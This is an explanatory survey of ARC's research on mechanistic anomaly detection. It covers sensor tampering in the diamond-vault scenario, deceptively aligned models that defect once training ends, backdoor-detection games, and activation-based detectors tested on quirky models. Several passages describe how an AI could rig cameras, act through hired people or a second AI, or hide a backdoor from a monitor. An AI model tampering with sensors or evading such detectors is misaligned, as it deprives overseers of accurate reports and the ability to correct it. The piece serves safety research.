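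Suppose nobody attempts a theft in any trusted case. "Nobody tried to steal it" then accounts for all of the behaviour on $D$, even though it omits both the clever defence and the tampering. This explanation fails to account for the diamond on camera both when the AI first stops a thief and when a robber rigs the camera. The procedure that looks for the least favourable sub-explanation gives both cases a score of zero, and changing $\varepsilon$ cannot separate them because neither occurs in $D$. Christiano worries that the detector may "work too well", flagging the successful defence as well as the tampering.

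Adding successful defences to the trusted set would help with those defences but not with one that nobody had thought of, and people want a capable AI partly to find solutions they would not think of themselves.

Vaniver, a commenter on ARC's post, argued that we will typically want things done for unusual reasons. If an AI designs a safe cure for a cancer that nobody can yet treat, the cure cannot work for the normal reason, because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but need not remain healthy for the normal reason. Xu says the same of the diamond, which should appear on camera for the normal reason but may be in the vault for any reason. Vaniver had already accepted that something like this might work for a patient, since there is a normal way for a healthy person to look healthy, but he was less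 sure about a design for a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy.

A detector can avoid some false alarms by monitoring only part of the system. Xu describes an AI with three parts: a policy that chooses an action, a predictor that forecasts what the cameras will show, and a classifier that checks the predicted picture for a diamond. Filan supposes that the devil appears and the AI can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess. The policy then has to compute chess moves for the first time, and a detector that monitored all three parts might flag this. Xu suggests leaving out the policy and checking only whether the chosen action puts a diamond on camera for the normal reason.

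Filan pointed out that developers would then have to build the network in separate parts or find the boundary inside a network trained as a whole, which is much like finding mechanisms. Xu said he had neither in mind and that a separate predictor would work if it was as good as the one the policy relied on, but he did not know how to ensure that and did not find the idea especially plausible. Even if it worked, winning at chess would still be a new way of keeping the diamond in the vault, so the detector would also need a way to ignore how the diamond came to be there.

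Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, doubts that anyone can correctly separate harmful anomalies from harmless new situations. In his example, no trusted case involves nanobots. A robber then sends a swarm of them to seize the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. He finds it hard to believe that a definition of "the usual reason" could include this battle, which relies on novel physics, and still exclude a rigged camera.

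Matolcsi and his colleagues agreed that a detector based only on examples would raise false alarms in cases like this one, but they disagreed about how strange a case would have to be to cause one. Matolcsi expected constant false alarms, even when a robber brought a somewhat different type of drill, while others thought it would take something more outlandish. He was not sure the disagreement meant anything, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could predict.

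In a comment on Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Hilton listed false positives among the objections most prominent in his mind. He added that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them. ARC's researchers have considered three ways to do so.

### Two sensors with a common cause

Christiano's proposal in ARC's post needs at least two sensors, and he does not think the problem can be fixed with only one. The normal reason for a good camera picture could be that the diamond is there, that nobody tried to steal it, or any other event in the chain that leads to the picture. A single reading does not show which of these reasons matters to people.

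Two sensors give more information than one because their readings agree. Xu's version has a camera and a scale, and a diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If the readings were unrelated, both sensors would report a diamond in 25% of cases, but they do so in 50% because the diamond causes both readings. The proposal is to trace the two readings back to their first shared cause. That cause is "the diamond is safe" both when nobody tried to steal the diamond and when a defence stopped the thief, but not when someone tampered with the sensors.

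The test for a new input has four steps:

1. Find the explanations that account for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases in which both sensors look good.
2. Keep those that also account for the camera reading on the new input, and separately for the reading from the plate.
3. Of these, take the explanation that accounts for the least of the agreement between the two readings on the new input.
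4. Flag the input if that amount is too low.

The second step is new, and requires the explanation to include whatever produced each reading this time, however unusual. The table shows which links Christiano would keep or drop.

| Link | Kept? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No theft → diamond safe | Yes | It is common on $D$ |
| Clever defence → diamond safe | Yes | After a defence, neither reading makes sense without it |
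| Diamond safe → camera looks good, and → plate looks good | Yes | They produce nearly all good readings on $D$ |
| Diamond safe → the two readings agree | Yes | It produces nearly all of the agreement on $D$ |
| Tampering → camera looks good, and → plate looks good | Yes | After tampering, neither reading makes sense without them |
| Tampering → the two readings agree | No | It is rare on $D$, and neither reading needs it |

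When a clever defence saves the diamond, the explanation has to include the defence to account for either sensor's reading. It also has to keep the link from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors, because of $D$. Since the defence makes the diamond safe, the explanation accounts for the agreement too, and the detector does not raise an alarm. When a robber tampers with both sensors, the explanation includes the tampering as a cause of each reading but can omit it as a cause of their agreement. The agreement then goes unexplained, so the detector flags the case.

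This means accepting an explanation on which the camera shows a diamond and the plate registers one, but it is not the case that both do. Xu granted that this sounds absurd. It is possible because such an explanation is a list of relationships, and the list doesn't have to include every relationship that follows logically from the others. In ARC's method of carrying means and covariances through a network, for example, someone can record the means of two quantities and leave out their covariance.

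The omission barely weakens the explanation on $D$, because both sensors are rarely wrong at once. Suppose that when there is no diamond, each sensor has an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting one. Both are then wrong in 0.01% of those cases. Since a diamond is present half the time, about one in 10,000 of the cases in which both sensors report a diamond is a double error. An explanation that assumes double errors never happen still accounts for 99.99% of the agreement on $D$, but for none of the agreement when someone has manipulated both sensors.

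Xu also gave an example of how the test would change an AI's choice of plan. A robber is coming, which never happened in training, and the AI controls five levers that cost $1 each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth switches on one sensor and the fifth switches on the other. An AI looking for the cheapest way to make both sensors report a diamond will pull the last two levers for $2. If it also has to pass the test, this tampering fails, so it will spend $3 on the wall. The wall is as new as the tampering, so a detector without the second step would flag both and leave the AI with no plan it could use.

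The proposal assumes that tampering affects each sensor through a separate mechanism. If the robber leaves a replica that looks and weighs the same as the diamond, a single object produces both readings, just as the diamond did. The test would catch this only if the explanation represented the replica and the diamond separately, rather than both as "an object that looks and weighs like the diamond". Christiano expects the real world to provide a far richer set of relationships than two sensors do, and some of these might distinguish the replica.

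Filan raised a different problem, which is that a helpful AI may change the sensors. Suppose the sensors include two people who watch camera feeds and report whether humanity is flourishing. An AI that kept them healthy, or helped them concentrate or talk to each other, would make their reports more accurate and might change how closely the reports agree. A detector could mistake this for tampering. Almost any improvement to electronics or human thinking might improve some sensor, so false alarms could be widespread.

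Xu was not sure of the answer. In the simplest arrangement, the AI protects people from outside threats, and people improve the sensors themselves. They could ask the AI for things already seen in training, such as a strawberry or some iron, by requiring that these appear for the normal reason, but he found it unclear how they could ask for a better camera. They would have to add new sensors gradually, because replacing every camera at once would leave them no way to check the labels. If they added a sixth camera, the AI would ignore it until they had collected a new trusted set covering all six, using the first five to check the labels.

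ARC did not develop the proposal much further. Christiano wrote that its success depended on how explanations and attributions would work, so he had mostly set it aside until that was settled. It looked plausible to him for simple explanations, such as those based on covariances. He told Vaniver that he was more confident in the choice of research problem than in this strategy, and that he expected it would be hard to say much about new situations before solving the problem without them.

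### Undoing part of a plan

Matolcsi considers the two-sensor test a precursor to a later proposal, which is based on the observation that tampering is fragile. It can fail if the AI carries out only part of its plan. Suppose the AI plans to let a thief take the diamond and rig two cameras to hide the theft. If it rigs only one, that camera shows a diamond and the other shows an empty vault. Leaving out a step of an honest plan doesn't make the cameras disagree. If the AI was going to lock the door but doesn't, the thief may take the diamond, but both cameras will show that it is gone.

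To use this, people would need a powerful model that predicts what the cameras will show after a given set of actions, and a way to get its predictions for cases where the AI carries out only some of them. They would reject the plan if any subset of its actions led to an inconsistent picture. A plan involving a nanobot battle could pass, because the test does not depend on whether anyone has seen such a plan before.

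Matolcsi calls the idea clever and thinks something like it might be useful in some cases, but he makes four objections.

The first is that nobody knows how to do it, and Matolcsi sees little connection with ARC's work on explanations. If the AI wrote its plans in English, people could delete half the sentences and see how the prediction changed, without any theory. Even if the plans were in a code that only the AI understood, people could delete or alter parts more or less at random. A related line of research, sometimes called getting the AI drunk, adds noise to a model's internal activity to see whether signs of deception appear. Matolcsi supports that work. ARC could contribute a more principled way of deleting parts of the reasons why a plan works, but as far as he knows, nobody at ARC ever explored how to do this. To him it felt like an idea ARC added once it realised that the original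 method would not work in new situations.

His second objection is the number of subsets. A plan with 50 separate actions has about a quadrillion, far too many to test one by one. Matolcsi does not worry much about this because he expects that an efficient search would do, and a simple calculation supports him. If a plan rigs $k$ cameras with one action each, and people delete each action with a probability of one half, the cameras will disagree with probability

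$$1 - 2^{1-k}.$$

This probability is one half for two cameras and 99.8% for ten, so a few random deletions would usually be enough. Finding the right subset would take longer if the plan were less simple.

The third objection is that an AI could tamper indirectly, by hiring people to rig the cameras or building another AI to do it. The hired people would rig every camera, but none if they weren't hired, so leaving out some of the AI's actions gives either a good picture or a bad one, and rarely an inconsistent one. ARC's answer, as Matolcsi understands it, is to delete parts of the explanation instead of actions. The explanation would include separate claims that the hired people will rig the first camera and that they will rig the second, and removing one of these claims would reveal the inconsistency.

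Matolcsi could not understand how this would work. An explanation of an honest defence also relies on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he does not know whether removing that fact would make the predicted picture inconsistent. If it did, the test would reject honest plans too. The explanation might also lack the parts that people would need to delete. We usually explain why there is food in a shop by saying that its staff are competent and that stocking the shelves is their job, without following each delivery. If the explanation for the camera pictures were only that the hired people are competent and want the cameras to show a diamond, there would be no separate claim about each camera to remove.

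A reply posted in 2026 under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, apparently by Christiano, accepts part of this. If an AI builds another AI, both people and the first AI will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. ARC's methods are meant to align systems of the present kind and are not guaranteed to align every system those systems go on to build.

The fourth objection is that an honest AI may itself be protecting the cameras. Suppose a robber wants to steal the diamond and rig ten cameras to hide the theft, and the AI defends the diamond and all ten cameras. If we delete the actions that protect the diamond and five of the cameras, the robber takes the diamond and rigs those five. They still show the diamond, while the other five show an empty vault. Because the cameras disagree, the test rejects an AI that did everything right. This is an awkward failure for a method meant to reduce false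 alarms, since a capable robber would probably try to rig the cameras too. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no solution to it. He considers it somewhat serious but worries more that nobody knows how to implement any of the proposal.

### Agreement with a slower trusted model

ARC often avoided the question of what should count as an anomaly by assuming that people already have a model they trust. In this setting, which Matolcsi calls safe distillation, a trusted model $T$ solves a task by reasoning at great length. Developers train a smarter model $U$ to give the same answers much faster. They worry that $U$ is a schemer that will give good answers only until it learns that training is over. An anomaly is then any case in which $U$ acts differently from how $T$ would.

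This definition does not depend on novelty, so $U$ can approve the nanobot defence without causing an alarm if $T$ would also have approved it after thinking for long enough. People could compare the two answers by running $T$ every time, but then they would gain nothing from having $U$. The detector therefore has to recognise a disagreement in about the time $U$ takes to answer.

This is possible in principle because $U$ learned to give the same answers as $T$, so something inside $U$ can presumably predict those answers even when $U$ gives a different one. As Matolcsi vaguely recalls the plan, researchers would look for parts of $U$ that play the same role as parts of $T$, and use them to work out what $T$ would have answered.

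Matolcsi objects that such matching parts may not exist. Let $U$ be a very good chess-playing network and $T$ be minimax, which works through every possible continuation of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Minimax would take exponentially long to run, but its answers are correct, and $U$ often chooses the same move. Matolcsi cannot imagine finding correspondences between $U$'s activity and the steps of minimax that would explain why they agree, or show when $U$ was playing a bad move on purpose.

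He is not much more hopeful about less extreme cases. $U$ might answer in a single pass through its network while $T$ writes out a long chain of reasoning, and it is unclear how to match the two. If they can also search the web or consult people, they will agree partly because of what is on the web and how people respond, which nobody can derive from either model. Safe distillation is strictly easier than the general problem, and ARC regards solving it as a necessary step. Matolcsi concludes that having $T$ hardly helps, and that researchers will still have to detect anomalies from a set of examples. By his account, most of ARC's theoretical work in his time there relied on assumptions of this kind, and ARC had not yet made concrete plans for the general case.

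Christiano has since described another way to notice when a chess program stops trying to win. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he says a good mechanistic explanation should let people estimate the program's chance of winning from a given position with less computation than playing out many games. The explanation would have to capture how the program's effort raises that chance, so the estimate would fall in games where it made no effort. This method would not require matching the network to minimax. But ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks this well, and Christiano expects a chess program to be about as hard to explain as a language model. Chess also has rules that define winning, while for most tasks people would have to find another quantity to estimate.

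### When can people flag everything new?

False alarms matter less if flagged cases can wait for inspection. Xu considers it acceptable to flag everything new and approve harmless mechanisms as they turn up, if the world is not changing too fast and the AI does not have to do new things that people can't understand.

The amount of inspection work depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a day and each inspection takes ten minutes. One false alarm per million decisions would mean ten minutes of work a day, while one per thousand would mean 1,000 inspections, enough to fill an eight-hour day for 21 people. If every input is new, as with the model that first sees the year 2024, people would have to inspect every decision, which amounts to doing without the AI.

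In ARC's post, Christiano says that flagging unfamiliar situations and having people oversee them may be enough to guard against deceptive alignment. Eliciting latent knowledge is more demanding, because people want to know whether the diamond is safe in exactly the situations that are unlike the trusted set. He adds that a system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable. It could carry out plans that no human understands, as long as the diamond kept appearing on camera by the same mechanism.

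Waiting does not help in the meteor case because the AI has to act before the meteor arrives. If the plan is beyond human understanding, people also could not decide whether to allow it by inspecting it for longer. Xu thinks that a method that worked only in the in-distribution half would help with deceptive alignment, or perhaps only some of it, and would give a version of eliciting latent knowledge that was not very useful. But he would be surprised if a method worked in only that half. He thinks the whole approach will most likely fail, and that if it succeeds, it will probably succeed in both halves.

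In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano more recently suggested estimating how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident, without carrying out the investigation. The estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. It should stay low when nanobots defend the diamond, however strange the defence, because investigators would open the vault and find the diamond. This method fails if the model takes over in a way that no investigation would reveal. People could instead estimate what a much larger investigation would find, with every AI switched off at the most damning moment, but Christiano considers even that far from fully reliable. He writes that researchers will eventually have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe, as well as to the observations themselves.

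## Can a hidden second mechanism always be detected in principle?

A detector has to answer in a reasonable time. Rigging a camera and filming a real diamond may be clearly different mechanisms, yet telling which one is behind a given prediction might take far too much computation. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano asks whether this could happen. ARC wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so a single exotic counterexample would matter.

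### Prime numbers and Carmichael numbers

Christiano's main example is the Fermat test, a quick check of whether a number $n$ is prime. Someone picks a random whole number $a$ below $n$ and passes $n$ if

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n,$$

which means that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. A prime passes for every $a$. Most other numbers soon fail. With $n = 15$ and $a = 2$, for example, $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2.

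Carmichael numbers are not prime but pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. A number $n$ always passes if it is a product of different primes and $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each of those primes $p$. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself, but 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560, so the same result has two quite different causes.

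Suppose people have run the test only on random numbers and came up with the idea of a prime to explain why some pass. They then ask an AI for a number that passes and has some other property. If that property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the AI may well return a Carmichael number. In an extreme case, they ask for a number above 3 that is divisible by 3. No prime has that property, so the AI can only return a composite number that passes, such as the Carmichael number 561. Similarly, an AI that searches for actions after which the cameras show smiling people may find ways to tamper with the cameras.

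For a counterexample, Christiano wants a function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that can make it output 1, and no known efficient way to tell which one is at work on a given input. The Fermat test meets the first condition but not the second, because better tests can efficiently tell its two mechanisms apart. One such test, Rabin-Miller, looks for numbers whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. If $n$ is prime, the only such numbers below $n$ are 1 and $n - 1$. For 561, the test finds 67 while computing powers of 2. Since $67^2 = 4{,}489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$, 561 cannot be prime.

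Christiano had no complete counterexample to the claim that "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable", but he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of it is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would apply to every possible circuit and have consequences for number theory as well as neural networks. The failure to find a counterexample is also weak evidence for the claim as long as nobody can define "distinct mechanisms" precisely.

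He adds that a calculation can depend on hidden structure without making it explicit. Suppose a table has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a random number wherever the worker can do the job and a zero everywhere else. The table's determinant, a single number calculated from its entries, will almost certainly be nonzero if every worker can have a different job, and will be zero if not. Yet the calculation never produces an assignment of workers to jobs.

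Even if a good test exists, training may not find it. People knew the Fermat test for many years before they discovered stronger tests in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into a stronger one automatically. A network might likewise learn a predictor that resembles the Fermat test even if the method for telling its mechanisms apart is harder to learn. Christiano would be more optimistic if someone found a recipe for the stronger test, such as "randomise these parts of the Fermat test", that took fewer parameters to write down than the Fermat test itself.

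If some mechanisms are indistinguishable, that is a problem for other approaches as well as mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers could not train a model to report tampering honestly if no efficient computation could recognise it, and interpretability would not help either. In some sense, even the model could not distinguish real people on camera from fake ones. Christiano finds this possibility extremely weird, and one of his fallback plans is to show that it cannot arise in a model that represents the world accurately enough to be dangerous. Another is to make the sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the real task.

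### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves results about a related problem in which the second mechanism changes the output. A Carmichael number, by contrast, gives the same output as a prime. The results are therefore more relevant to a model that begins to misbehave than to one that correctly predicts rigged footage.

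They define a game over a class of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of ordinary inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at the trigger, but on no more than a small share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs:

$$f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*), \qquad P_{x \sim D}\big(f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big) \leq \varepsilon.$$

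4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender can read the function's full description and see its output on as many ordinary inputs as they like. The attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance.

The order of these steps is essential. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on one secret 20-bit string and 0 on all others. If the attacker saw the trigger before choosing $f$, they could make the trigger the secret string of $f$ and give $f^*$ a different secret string at random, in effect removing a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would then receive a function with a random secret string and an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess.

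Under the real rules, the attacker commits to $f$ before the trigger is drawn at random. The trigger is almost certainly not the secret string of $f$, so $f$ outputs 0 there and $f^*$ must output 1. Only about one in a million ordinary inputs produces a 1, so the defender can flag every input that does.

### What a defender with unlimited time can do

For an arbitrary class, the answer depends on its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label with 0s and 1s in every possible way. For example, the class of rules of the form "output 1 if the number is at least $c$" has VC dimension 1. These rules can give a single number either label, but no rule outputs 1 on the smaller of two numbers and 0 on the larger. The VC dimension of a neural network is roughly its number of parameters.

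If $d$ is the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)$ stands for a quantity proportional to $d\,\varepsilon$, up to a constant factor. The defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

When $\varepsilon$ is larger, the attacker can defeat the defender by taking $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way, labelling them at random, and then reversing the trigger's label. The result is also a random labelling, so the defender cannot tell it from the original. The attack changes the label of one input in $d$, so it is possible only if $\varepsilon$ is at least about $1/d$.

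When $\varepsilon$ is small, the defender can work out the original function's probable output on an input and compare it with the received function's output. Suppose $d$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. The defender runs the received function on 200,000 random inputs and trains a new model on the results. The chance that $f^*$ differs from $f$ on any of these inputs is at most about 18%. If it differs on none, the new model has learned from $f$ alone. If it was also trained with the best learning method for this purpose, it predicts the output of $f$ on a new random input with an error rate of at most about 0.05%.

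The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote, which makes it very unlikely that altered inputs decide the result. If the vote disagrees with the received function at the given input, the defender flags that input. In this example, the defender wins at least about 99.85% of the time.

The proof also requires the trigger to be random. A model that is usually right about $f$ on random inputs will usually be right at a random trigger, but an attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input the new models get wrong. The new models are like an explanation that is not too strict, since they reproduce the function's ordinary behaviour and omit behaviour too rare to appear in a modest sample.

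### What a defender with limited time can do

The learning method in this proof takes exponential time. The defender can use a fast one instead if the class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, which means that a fast algorithm can almost always learn a close approximation to any function in the class from random examples. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore also efficiently defendable.

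A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues construct such a class, in which each function looks random and has one special-cased input. Nobody can learn such a function efficiently from examples, but a defender who reads its description can easily tell whether a given input is the special case. They have not found a natural example, but they suggest that circuits with few layers may be one.

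Widely used cryptographic assumptions imply that some backdoors in general circuits are undetectable to any efficient defender, even one who has the trigger. A defender with unlimited time could detect them by the voting method if $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

### Deep leaves in decision trees

Detection is faster than learning for decision trees. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and each bit's value determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. The depth of a leaf is the number of checks needed to reach it. If all inputs are equally likely, an input reaches a given leaf of depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$.

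The 20-bit backdoor from earlier can take this form. The original tree checks the first bit and outputs it. The backdoored tree outputs 1 when the first bit is 1, and otherwise compares the remaining 19 bits with the trigger's one by one, stopping at the first mismatch. Most inputs reach a leaf within a few steps, but the trigger reaches one only after all 20 checks.

The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a very deep leaf. To see why this works in general, suppose the trigger reaches a leaf of depth $a$ in $f$ and one of depth $b$ in $f^*$. Reaching both leaves fixes at most $a+b$ bits, so at least a share $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs reach both. The two trees disagree on every one of these inputs, so

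$$2^{-(a+b)} \leq \varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-20}$, the depths must add up to at least 20. But $a$ is probably small, because the attacker chose $f$ before seeing the trigger and random inputs rarely reach deep leaves. In a tree with 21 leaves, at most 21 in 1,024 random inputs, or about 2%, reach a depth of 10 or more. A defender who flags every input that does will be wrong at most about 2% of the time.

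This takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, and the defender doesn't need to run it on any other input. The researchers call it a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its output. They found few other examples. A counterexample by Thomas Read shows why a similar check may fail for logical formulas.

Read starts with a formula that outputs 1 when the last two of $n$ bits are both 1. The backdoored version also outputs 1 on a trigger, a string of 1s that ends in a single 0. The plain way to write this version includes a part that checks whether the first $n-1$ bits are all 1. For 20 bits, this is true of only one string in 524,288, so the part would stand out when the trigger arrived. But Read finds an equivalent formula that mixes this check with the ordinary calculation. In that formula, every gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of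 the time, so a defender looking for unusual activity at each gate would see nothing odd. Rewriting the formula before looking might expose the backdoor.

### Attempts to state the problem precisely

In notes on this work, *backdoors and deceptive alignment*, Westover suggests that inserting a backdoor essentially requires adding an "if statement" for the trigger, which a defender who has the trigger and the function's description should be able to notice. Westover proves this for single-gate circuits. For example, an AND gate with few inputs outputs 1 so often that no other function in the class is close to it, so an attacker must start with a gate that has many inputs and almost always outputs 0. The random trigger will then almost certainly give 0 in the original and 1 in the backdoored version, and the defender can flag every 1. The cryptographic result means that this intuition cannot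 lead to a fast defence that works for all circuits, and Read's formula shows how the "if statement" can blend into the rest of the calculation.

Westover has also tried to restate the game in terms of blacklists for the case where all inputs are equally likely. Each function gets a short blacklist of inputs to flag. If two functions are close, every input on which they differ must be on at least one of their blacklists. A random trigger is unlikely to be on the original function's short blacklist, so it will usually be on the backdoored function's blacklist, and the defender will flag it.

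Westover proposes that a function's blacklist contain its "unpopular opinions", the inputs on which most functions close to it give a different output. A loose conjecture is that a successful defence should not have to blacklist substantially more than these inputs.

But Westover also gives an awkward example with four functions defined on the same 12 inputs. Their outputs on the first six inputs are 011011, 001110, 100100 and 110001, and they all output 0 on the other six. Two functions count as close if they differ on at most three inputs. Each function has two close neighbours, and differs from one on three of the first six inputs and from the other on the remaining three. At least one neighbour therefore agrees with it on any input, so none of its outputs is unpopular and its blacklist is empty. Yet an attacker could swap any function for a neighbour. The four neighbouring pairs have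 12 differences between them, and each difference needs its own entry on a blacklist, so some function must have at least three of the 12 inputs on its blacklist. However, nobody can settle the conjecture until "substantially more" has an exact meaning.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives a more exact version, for circuits, of ARC's assumption that an explanation always exists. The conjecture is that if a circuit has a particular property, one that a random circuit would almost never have by chance, then a fairly short string can express the structure responsible for it. Even if this is true, people might be unable to find that string or use it to tell which mechanism is at work on a particular input.

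### What this implies for trained networks

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the original function to a reliably cooperative model, the backdoored function to a deceptively aligned model, and the trigger to an input that reveals that training is over.

The result for unlimited computation seems encouraging. Suppose developers train a billion-parameter network on a billion examples. A deceptive version that differed from the cooperative one on one input in a million would misbehave about a thousand times during training, and training would probably correct it. A deceptive model that survives training should therefore differ on a much smaller share of inputs, and the defender can win when the share is that small.

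However, ARC doubts that the voting method would work on such a model. The method relies on the trigger being random, whereas a deceptive model would decide when to defect by reasoning about its situation. The defender would also have to train new models, and if ordinary training produced a deceptive model the first time, it might do so again. Other ways of making a function more "normal" have a similar problem, because consistently pursuing a single goal may be simpler than having many separate habits. A mechanistic defence seems more promising, since the defender could look for the part of the computation in which the model concludes that training is over.

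The cryptographic result depends on a deliberate and very precise construction that ordinary training is unlikely to produce, so it does not show that such training creates undetectable backdoors. But ARC considers it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to understand most of what happens inside one. Developers can also observe the whole training process, an advantage the defender in the game lacks. Even the undetectable backdoors are easy to detect for anyone who knows the secret used to build them.

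For this reason, ARC proposes new versions of the game that give the defender a record of how the attacker built the function, limit the attacker's computation, or require the original function to be learned from data. In another version, the attacker can choose the trigger, but the trigger must meet a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

A later variant, *Safe Distillation with a Powerful Untrusted AI*, gives the defender access to an extremely capable AI. The AI supplies a function that is supposed to match a trusted one, and the defender can test the trusted function on some inputs before deployment. The defender then asks the AI how many functions in the class agree with all of these tests and, for each new input, whether more than 99% of those functions give the same output as the supplied function. The AI must prove its answers through interactive proofs, in which a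 weak checker can catch a much more powerful prover making a false claim by questioning it. If the AI cannot prove its answers, the defender flags the input.

With this help, the defender wins more than 98% of the time, even for the general circuits that an efficient defender cannot protect alone. But the AI must do impossibly large calculations, the defender must consult it about every input during deployment, and the trigger is still random.

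It is also possible to correct an output without detecting anything. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe this approach, called oblivious defence, which uses structure in the data to avoid relying on the model's answer to any one input. The simplest illustration is a function $f$ that should satisfy $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$. To find its value at a suspicious input $x$, we can pick a random $r$ and compute

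$$f(x + r) - f(r).$$

If all inputs are equally likely and addition wraps around, $x+r$ and $r$ are each completely random, so they will almost never hit a rare trigger, even if an attacker chose $x$. Christiano and colleagues cite related work from 2024 on efficient defences of this type for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. Language models have no known structure that would let someone replace a suspicious prompt with random ones and calculate the right answer from the results.

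## How well do detectors based on a model's activations work?

Nobody can yet write a heuristic explanation of a large language model, so most existing detectors instead use a statistical summary of its activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing an input. Researchers run the model on the trusted set, fit a probability distribution to the resulting activations, score each new input by how far its activations lie from this distribution, and flag inputs with high scores. The distribution serves as a crude explanation of how the model normally works, so it should describe a new input badly if a different mechanism is active.

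### Measuring distance from the trusted set

The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance. Let $x$ be the list of activations on the new input, $\mu$ their average on the trusted set, and $\Sigma$ the matrix of their variances and covariances there. The distance is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance of a single activation is the number of standard deviations between it and the mean. When there are several activations, the distance also accounts for how they vary together.

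Suppose a network has two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on the trusted set, and a correlation of 0.9, so they are usually high or low together. The formula becomes

$$d^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}.$$

One new input has activations (2, 2) and another has (2, −2). Each activation is two standard deviations from its mean, so a rule that checks activations one at a time, like the widget factory's, would treat the two inputs alike. But the Mahalanobis distance is 2.05 for the first input and 8.94 for the second, because the two activations rarely move in opposite directions on the trusted set.

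Two settings control how much of this detail the detector uses. The first is the number of directions it keeps. Researchers can rank the directions by how much the trusted activations vary along them and keep only the top few. In the example, the top direction is the one in which both activations rise together. A detector that kept only this direction would give (2, −2) a score of zero.

The second setting is a constant that researchers add to every variance to keep the calculation stable, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) does for one of its comparison methods. Adding 1 to each variance in the example lowers the distance of (2, −2) from 8.94 to 2.70, which is not far above the new distance of 1.66 for (2, 2).

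The contents of the trusted set matter as well, because the distribution widens to cover whatever is in it. If 5% of the trusted cases had activations of (2, −2), refitting the distribution would reduce the distance of that point from 8.9 to 3.9. More generally, if a share $p$ of the trusted cases have the same anomalous activations, the distance of that point cannot exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

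however far it lies from the other cases. For 5% the limit is about 4.4. This is the problem of strictness in statistical form.

### Alice and Bob

To test such detectors, Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI trained the "quirky" models of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* on questions with two possible answers. When the prompt names Alice, the model gives the correct answer. When it names Bob, the model follows a fixed faulty rule. There are 12 tasks, each with its own rule, including these:

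| Task | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the first digit of the result is one too high |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes, if it lies east of Greenwich |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
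| Entailment | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Contradict, if the second contains a word such as "not" |
| SciQ (science questions) | Is this answer correct? | Yes, if the answer appears in the accompanying passage |

Bob's rule often gives the right answer. Berlin, for example, is east of Greenwich and in the Northern Hemisphere, so Alice and Bob both say yes, but for different reasons. A detector should flag Bob's answer about Berlin even though it is correct.

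Mallen and Belrose made 96 quirky models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 tasks. Their trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. The detector had to distinguish Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest, so even the normal test cases were harder than anything in the trusted set.

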